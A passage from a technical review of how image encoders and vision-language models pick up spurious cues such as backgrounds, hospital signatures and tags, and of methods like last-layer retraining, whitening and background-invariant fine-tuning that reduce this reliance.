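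Mohamud and Brink trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of dogs and cats, then tested it on four other pairs of objects without further training. Its "dog" and "cat" outputs separated camels from beds and cattle from beds with high accuracy, but were slightly worse than guessing for coffee and coins, or coffee and bread. The proposed explanation is that camels and cattle, like dogs, are usually outdoors. But a camel also looks more like a dog than a bed does, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

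If the background helped the model classify images, a test set from the same source would not reveal it. Mohamud and Brink suggest that good results from retraining only the last layer may be a sign that the tasks are correlated. High linear-probe accuracy is therefore not enough to show that an encoder represents the right features.

### Interference from old classes

An adapted model can also respond to the classes from its original training. *What Happens to the Source Domain in Transfer Learning?* (Alnouri and Alsallakh, 2023) tested whether a fine-tuned image model could still recognise those classes, and found that the knowledge it retained could interfere with learning and recognising the new ones. A follow-up, *Detrimental Memories in Transfer Learning* (Alnouri, Wroge and Alsallakh, 2024), showed that this knowledge can disrupt how a fine-tuned model handles particular inputs.

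"Memories" here means knowledge of whole classes, such as what a tennis ball looks like, not memorisation of single images. The CIFAR-10 experiment with tennis balls seems to be an example of the same problem. The adapted network has no output for "tennis ball", but its encoder still responds to one, and the new head turns that response into a score for some other class.

Alnouri and colleagues also developed a way to find inputs where such interference is likely. Developers can then add training images for those cases or change the training objective. This could help because the main difficulty in correcting a bias with new data is knowing what to add.

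### Choosing a source dataset for medical images

Medical datasets are often small, so many developers start from ImageNet weights. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared these with weights from RadImageNet, a medical image collection that includes CT, MR and ultrasound scans but no X-rays. They fine-tuned four convolutional architectures to detect lung masses in X-rays and CT scans, and atelectasis (partial lung collapse) in X-rays. The fine-tuning sets had 248 to 500 images.

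The researchers added a cue to the positive images in each fine-tuning set, with a probability between 0 and 1. The cues were a small written tag, a slight smoothing of the image, faint noise and, for atelectasis, the patient's gender. In the misleading test set, the cue appeared in all the negative images instead.

As the correlation grew, results improved on ordinary test data and got worse on the misleading set. When the share of lung masses accompanied by the tag in the CT training data rose from 0% to 100%, AUC on the misleading set fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for ImageNet networks. At 0.02, a network rates almost every healthy image as more likely to be diseased than almost every diseased one. For RadImageNet networks, AUC fell to 0.22. With smoothing as the cue, it fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet networks and from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet networks.

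RadImageNet helped more with some cues than others. The difference between the two pre-training datasets was smaller for gender, though still statistically significant. For noise in X-rays, models pre-trained on either dataset relied on the cue to a similar extent, possibly because RadImageNet has no X-rays. On ordinary test data without a planted cue, the two datasets gave similar results, so standard accuracy would not have shown which to choose.

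Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that ImageNet networks respond to tags because letters help to identify some ImageNet classes, such as computer keyboards. That would be an inherited sensitivity. But networks with random starting weights also did about as badly as ImageNet networks on the misleading CT images, and they had nothing to inherit. A simpler explanation for the CT results is that all the networks learned the cue from the new data, and RadImageNet gave them better medical features to use instead. (The randomly initialised networks seemed robust on X-rays of lung masses, but mainly because they tended to call every image negative.)

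*From Cats to CTs* (Juodelyte, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, found that networks pre-trained on the two source datasets also had different internal representations, which became less similar during fine-tuning. Existing scores for predicting which source dataset will transfer best did poorly on medical images. The thesis proposes a better score, but it predicts accuracy on the new task, and accuracy did not reveal the difference in robustness.

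### Hospital signatures

Hospitals leave identifying marks on their images even when nobody plants a tag. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained a network to identify which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. The network was almost perfect, compared with 25% accuracy for guessing. Similar marks may have helped the COVID classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues examined.

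Fine-tuning does not remove a spurious cue if it remains useful. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a part of a chest X-ray model that picked up written annotations in the corners of images. After full fine-tuning, it still picked them up in 121 of the 123 images where it had before. The annotations were associated with particular hospitals, which had different rates of disease, so they helped predict disease and training would not have discouraged their use. The overall rate of this behaviour rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, which is a rise of two images out of 200 if the 123 images are the original 61.5%. This is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that fine-tuning may strengthen the behaviour.

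Microscope images of tissue also carry traces of the hospital they came from, because laboratories cut and stain tissue differently and use different scanners. Pathology encoders pick up these differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the representations were organised more by hospital than by biology. Errors made by classifiers built on these representations could be traced to images of other classes from the same hospital. For example, a classifier that goes by similarity would call a tumour image healthy if the closest image showed healthy tissue from the same hospital.

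In June 2026, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published a larger test, PathoROB, in *Nature Communications*. It contains about 100,000 image patches of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work. The researchers balanced the datasets to compare how much an encoder represents biology with how much it represents the hospital. Simple classifiers identified the hospital from 20 encoders' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

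PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, is higher when images that lie close together in an encoder's representation tend to share a tissue or cancer type, and lower when they tend to share a hospital instead. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports, from an earlier version of the study, that the 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and removing hospital differences from the representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals, even when the researchers combined the two.

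An encoder that represents the hospital does not necessarily cause errors. If tumours are equally common at every hospital in the new training data, a probe gains little by using the hospital's signature. Errors become a risk when disease rates differ between hospitals, as they usually do, because some hospitals treat more severe cases.

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) fitted linear probes to 20 frozen encoders, strengthened the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, and measured how much accuracy the probes lost. It expressed the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance, so a probe that falls from 90% to 80% on a two-class task has lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Encoders that separated biology from hospital more clearly beforehand lost less on every benchmark. Some of the loss came from the difficulty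 of transferring to unseen hospitals rather than from reliance on the planted correlation.

Developers can therefore check an encoder for this weakness before adapting it, and try to repair it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) trained ten encoders to be less sensitive to stains and scanners, which raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. It also reports better results on later tasks, with no trade-off. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) examined the representations more closely and found gains in the index of 0.048 to 0.366, depending on the encoder. The weakest encoders gained the most, and scores tended to converge at about 0.9.

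On one of the three datasets, the share of neighbouring images with the same biological class fell slightly, by 0.010 to 0.030 for every encoder. Average accuracy in classifying images by their nearest neighbours rose or fell by no more than 0.005. At an index of 0.9, the representation still contains some hospital information, and a probe trained on data from hospitals with very different disease rates could use it.

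## Whether larger pre-training or retraining removes the reliance

Adding balanced examples to the new data only corrects for cues that someone has noticed, whereas a better encoder might also protect against unnoticed ones.

### Larger models and more data

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea on Waterbirds by training an ordinary linear probe on each of several frozen networks of different sizes. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of them. "Hashtags" means pre-training on SWAG, a collection of images labelled with hashtags, and RegNetY is a family of convolutional networks.

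| Encoder | ImageNet | Hashtags | Hashtags, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY 16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 82.1% | 90.1% |

Network size made little difference with ImageNet alone, where a ResNet-152 (67.1%) did slightly worse than a ResNet-50 (69.7%). Larger networks were clearly better only after pre-training on the hashtag images.

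The best result, 90.1%, was about one point above that of a ResNet-50 trained with cue labels to do well on the worst group. Mehta and colleagues also compare it with 72% for training "from scratch", but that baseline was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Waterbirds, so the comparison is between a small pre-trained network and a very large one. They used worst-group accuracy to choose the learning rate and weight decay, so their method still needs some cue labels.

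In the 2023 version of their paper, Ghosal and colleagues found similar gains with full fine-tuning. Pre-training on the larger version of ImageNet instead of the common one raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 87.5% for Swin-Base, a vision transformer, and from 60.3% to 80.5% for a large ResNet. With either kind of pre-training, both networks classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including the exceptions. The benefit of the larger dataset was therefore that the networks learned something from the exceptions that also worked on new images. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that networks with less pre-training are more prone to memorise.

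Larger pre-training helps less when the dataset contains few exceptions to the spurious correlation. Cutting Waterbirds to a tenth of its size, which left five waterbirds on land, reduced the worst-group accuracy of one transformer with the larger pre-training from 82.5% to 60.6%.

Ghosal and colleagues disagree with Mehta and colleagues about whether good frozen features are enough. In Ghosal's experiments, a ViT-B/16 scored 89.3% after full fine-tuning but 68.3% with a linear probe. The smaller ViT-S/16 scored 85.5% and 35.9%, respectively. Its probe correctly classified only 39.3% of its worst training group, so it had not even fitted the exceptions it was trained on. The two papers' results are compatible, since the ViT-B/16 probes in the table also scored between 65% and 78%. Only the much larger ViT-H/14 reached 90% without fine-tuning on Waterbirds.

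### Newer encoders

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports probes on newer encoders, with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 67.4% for SigLIP 2 and 61.6% for a CLIP model trained on LAION, both using the ViT-B/16 architecture. The hashtag encoder of the same size had reached 74.9% in 2022, so newer pre-training does not guarantee a high score. The two studies fitted their probes differently, however, so a gap of a few points means little. A linear probe on DINOv3 can also rely on spurious cues, such as the rail tracks and graffiti in the train experiment by Bender and colleagues.

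When the training data contained no exceptions to the pairing of bird and background, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.9% for SigLIP 2 and 24.5% for CLIP. Fine-tuning the whole encoder did not help, with scores of 19.4% and 23.8%. A classifier can fit such data using either the bird or the background. Better pre-training can make the bird easier to use, but it cannot determine which of the two the labels are meant to name.

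### Overlap between pre-training and the test

Some of the gain from pre-training may be specific to birds. In the experiments of Mehta and colleagues, further training on ImageNet raised the ViT-H/14's score on Waterbirds from 82.1% to 90.1%. Scale is unlikely to explain this increase. ImageNet has many bird classes, so the further training may have helped by teaching the encoder to tell birds apart. If so, results on Waterbirds overstate how well pre-training protects against spurious correlations for objects that its labels do not cover. Repeating the further training without the bird classes would test this.

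Overlap is probably not the whole explanation, because Ghosal and colleagues also found gains on CelebA faces, where knowing bird species doesn't help. With the larger ImageNet, a transformer's worst-group accuracy at recognising grey hair rose from 87.2% to 93.7%, while the large ResNet's rose by only 1.5 points.

### SpuriVerse

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are trained on far more varied data than any ImageNet classifier. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations that still mislead them. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, out of 55,911 in four existing benchmarks. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

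Each suspected cue was tested on ten generated pictures with it and ten without it. A cue was kept if it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points. This left 124 patterns, each with one original photograph and ten generated pictures containing the cue.

None of the 15 models tested in SpuriVerse did better than guessing on the original photographs. The best two scored 37.9%, compared with 40.7% for guessing, while all 15 scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The scores are low partly because every photograph was chosen from GPT-4o's errors, and models tend to make similar mistakes. On the generated pictures, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%. SpuriVerse is therefore good evidence that spurious cues exist in models trained on web-scale data, but it does not show how often they cause errors. The models date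 from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A prompt warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the photographs from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on some of the patterns and tested them on others.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen patterns | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen patterns | Llama, ordinary questions |
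|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original photographs | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

They suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distractions, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because it had depended on shortcuts. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to avoid the most obvious answer. The answer suggested by the prominent cue is always wrong in the generated training pictures but often right in ordinary questions, which would explain both the gain and the loss. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without the cue would help distinguish the two explanations.

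### When the linear head learns the cue

Errors on unusual images can come from the encoder or from the linear head on top of it. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, separated these two sources of error using images that combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. The training images paired every 0 with a car and every 1 with a plane, while the test images paired digits and photographs at random.

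The researchers trained encoders on the correlated pictures, froze them, and fitted two linear heads to classify the vehicle, one using the correlated pictures and the other using randomly paired ones. The linear head bias is the second head's accuracy minus the first's, both measured on randomly paired test pictures. The table gives averages for each kind of encoder. Autoencoders learn to reconstruct an image from its representation.

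| Encoder training | Head from correlated pictures | Head from random pairs | Linear head bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 50.7% | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Autoencoders | 50.6% | 79.9% | 29.3 |
| Self-supervised | 51.3% | 86.1% | 34.8 |

With the usual head, none of the encoders did better than guessing, which gives 50%. The second head showed that the self-supervised encoders had represented the vehicle. The encoder trained with labels had not, because the digit was enough to predict the label and training didn't reward representing anything more. This is an extreme case, with small networks and a very simple cue that always matched the label. But it shows that a low probe score can come from the head failing to use a feature as well as from the encoder failing to represent it, and only the second problem requires a new encoder.

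### Last-layer retraining

If the encoder does represent the core feature, replacing the head may be enough. The method that Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting has four steps:

1. Train or fine-tune a network on all the available data in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a small set with equally many images from each combination of label and cue.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new linear classifier to the frozen encoder's representations of the balanced set. A penalty sets many of its weights to zero, because there are fewer images than numbers in the representation.
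4. Repeat this with ten different balanced samples and average the weights.

The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced sample from it has 224 images. A balanced sample from the validation set can have 532. In the table, average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
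|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| New last layer, balanced training images | 90.2% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 90.6% |
| New last layer, balanced validation images | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Encoder trained without exceptions | 31.9% | 96.0% | 21.7% | 95.2% |
| Same encoder, new last layer | 89.9% | 94.3% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

A linear layer can only reweight the numbers that the encoder already produces. So if a new layer recognises waterbirds on land, the encoder must have represented the birds well enough, and the old layer must have given them too little weight. The strongest evidence for this is in the last two rows, where a new layer fitted to a few images of waterbirds on land raised worst-group accuracy from 32% to 90%, even though the encoder had never been fine-tuned on such images.

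The method's success depends partly on pre-training. Without ImageNet weights, it did much worse on Waterbirds, which has too few images to train a good encoder from scratch, but it worked on CelebA either way. Using ImageNet weights without fine-tuning on the new data gave poor results on both datasets.

Memorisation affects which images suit the balanced set. An encoder that has trained on the 56 waterbirds on land represents them differently from new waterbirds on land, so a head fitted to those 56 is less accurate on new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore recommend using images that the encoder has not trained on. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy by about 8 points.

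Last-layer retraining needs labels for the cue and images that break the correlation, so it can't be used when the correlation in the available data is perfect. It also fails if the encoder has lost the core feature, as the label-trained encoder of Shi and colleagues had. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the core feature was hard to recover from the same combination of digits and photographs when the encoder was trained on a perfect correlation. When simpler images, such as clothing, replaced the photographs, a new last layer could still recover the core feature.

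Fitting a new final layer also cannot change a network's preferences as much as retraining the whole network can. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new final layer to a ResNet-50 using stylised images, its shape bias rose from 21% to 34%, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained entirely on such images had a shape bias of 81%. The new layer also reduces reliance only on the cue that was balanced in the retraining data, so reliance on another cue, such as the carton watermark, can remain.

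### Whitening

Whitening rotates the representation to uncorrelated axes and gives every axis the same variance before anyone fits a head. This removes the linear probe's bias toward high-variance directions. The method doesn't require labels for the spurious cue, or even a suspicion that one exists.

Besides the 13.5-point gain on Waterbirds, Holstege and colleagues found a significant gain in worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Accuracy averaged equally over the groups rose on both datasets. The rotation is essential because rescaling each number in the representation separately leaves the numbers correlated, so the representation's variance can still be much larger in some directions than in others. On Waterbirds, this separate rescaling, a common step before fitting a probe, gave a result about 10 points worse than no rescaling.

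They also derived the weights of a max-margin classifier after whitening, for artificial data with a core feature, a cue and random noise. The formulas apply to large datasets with more noise coordinates than examples. If the cue is five times as large as the core feature and agrees with the label in 90% of the training data, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the score of a typical ordinary example and the cue about 0.02, so reversing the cue hardly changes the score.

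The same formulas show that whitening fails when the number of noise coordinates is only slightly larger than the number of training examples. The classifier uses its weights on the noise to fit individual training examples, and these weights add a random amount to the score of each new example. If ψ is the number of noise coordinates divided by the number of training examples, the variance of this random amount is about 0.01/(ψ − 1) in this case. At ψ = 2, the typical size of the random amount is 0.1, which is harmless. At ψ = 1.01, it is about 1, as large as the contribution of the core feature, and the classifier mislabels roughly one new example in six.

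Whitening performs poorly when there are about as many features as examples, because some directions then have almost no variance in the training data by chance. Whitening magnifies these directions enormously, and the classifier can use them to memorise the training examples. In simulations with 1,000 examples, performance was indeed poor when the number of features equalled the number of examples (ψ = 1).

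Holstege and colleagues avoid this with a shrinkage estimator, which corrects the estimated variance of each axis before rescaling. On the real benchmarks, it was not significantly better than plain whitening. A ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers and Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so the uncorrected estimates were already fairly reliable. The largest DINOv3 encoder outputs 4,096 numbers, so the correction could matter much more with the same training set.

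Whitening also works on the assumption that high-variance directions are the spurious ones, which was not true on MultiNLI. It improved last-layer retraining further on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other datasets, where the retrained classifiers already depended less on high-variance directions.

### Background-invariant encoders

A third approach changes the encoder itself, so that it stops representing the background. The method in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* pastes each object cut out of a photograph onto many random backgrounds and averages the frozen encoder's representations of the resulting images. A copy of the encoder then learns to produce this average, called the anchor, whenever the object appears on a new background.

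The averaging works if each representation is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. The object part is the same in every picture, while the varying background parts largely cancel out. Averaging over 100 backgrounds typically reduces the background's effect to a tenth of what it is with one.

The anchors also preserve what the encoder had learned about the objects. Replacing them with one random target for waterbirds and another for landbirds still gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on generated pictures, but accuracy could be as low as 11.7% on real photographs.

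The table compares methods for SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds. Average accuracy is measured on a test set with the same number of images in each group. The last column gives results for training data without exceptions.

| Method | Extra information needed | Average | Worst group | Worst group, no exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | 83.6% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Cue labels and exceptions | 94.6% | 92.2% | – |
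| Encoder trained to classify objects on random backgrounds | Cut-out objects with class labels | 93.8% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Background-invariant encoder | Cut-out objects | 95.3% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

The method's main advantage is in the last column. With exceptions available, last-layer retraining does almost as well and is much simpler.

Waterbirds is a favourable test because the researchers built their training pictures from the same two collections of birds and backgrounds as the dataset. Worst-group accuracy also improved on real photographs. It was more than 10 points higher than with the original encoders for two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal. For cars and trucks on perfectly correlated backgrounds, it was 30 points higher with CLIP, even though the cut-out training objects included no trucks.

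The cut-outs need not be numerous or exact. In tests with CLIP, 50 objects on many backgrounds came within 3 points of the result from about 5,000. Using rectangular boxes instead of precise outlines reduced worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%.

The new encoder is deliberately worse at recognising backgrounds, so it would be a poor choice for sorting photographs by habitat. This drawback does not show in the average accuracy, which rose. The method also requires a cue that can be separated from the object, so it cannot be used for gender in pictures of faces.

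### Swapping backgrounds in the training images

Background swapping, which Roder and Schweighofer automate, changes the training images but keeps the usual objective. If the same bird appears on many backgrounds with the same label, the background no longer helps predict that label.

The third row of the table shows a control that used the same generated pictures and the same amount of computation as the researchers' own method, but no anchors. It improved worst-group accuracy by 21 points when the Waterbirds training data contained exceptions and by 55 when it did not. Most of the benefit of the background-invariant encoder therefore seems to come from training on objects against varied backgrounds. The anchors add 5 points in the first case and 16 in the second.

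Swapping backgrounds requires a way to separate objects from them, but it doesn't require background labels. It can also reduce accuracy when the background is informative, as Xiao and colleagues found with random backgrounds.

### Concept-guided fine-tuning

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) directs a classifier to particular parts of an object, whereas cutting out the whole object treats all of it as equally useful and everything else as irrelevant. A language model lists concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a segmentation model finds them in the training images. The list can include helpful context, such as water for a duck.

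Fine-tuning then uses attribution maps computed with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One term in the loss raises the relevance of patches that contain a concept, and another lowers the relevance of all other patches. A third keeps the classifier confident in its own predictions, because accuracy drops without this term. The fine-tuning uses only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, and no manual annotation.

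The table gives the average change in accuracy for four models, three of them transformers. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that earlier ImageNet models got wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test set | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.4 points | +0.4 points |
| ImageNet-A | +7.3 points | +8.0 points |
| ObjectNet | +6.1 points | +6.5 points |
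| Artistic renditions | +4.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Sketches | +2.4 points | +0.8 points |

The gains on other classes suggest that the models did not just memorise which parts matter for the 500 classes. The models also did no worse on average on ordinary ImageNet photographs. But these tests do not isolate a cue, and Elisha and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, so the gains cannot be compared with those on Waterbirds. The attribution maps also matched the objects better after fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence because the models were trained to produce maps that match.

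Most of the benefit on ImageNet-A may come from suppressing the background. For one transformer, accuracy rose from 16.1% to 24.1% with masks of the whole object and to 26.1% with concept masks. In another test, removing the part of the loss that lowers relevance outside the concepts reduced accuracy from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the part that raises relevance inside them made almost no difference. The 2-point advantage of concept masks over whole-object masks is uncertain, because the paper reports accuracies from 24.1% to 27.8% for what seems to be the same fine-tuned model. Their advantage is clearer on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where accuracy rose by 1.0 point with concept masks and fell by 1.3 points with whole-object masks.
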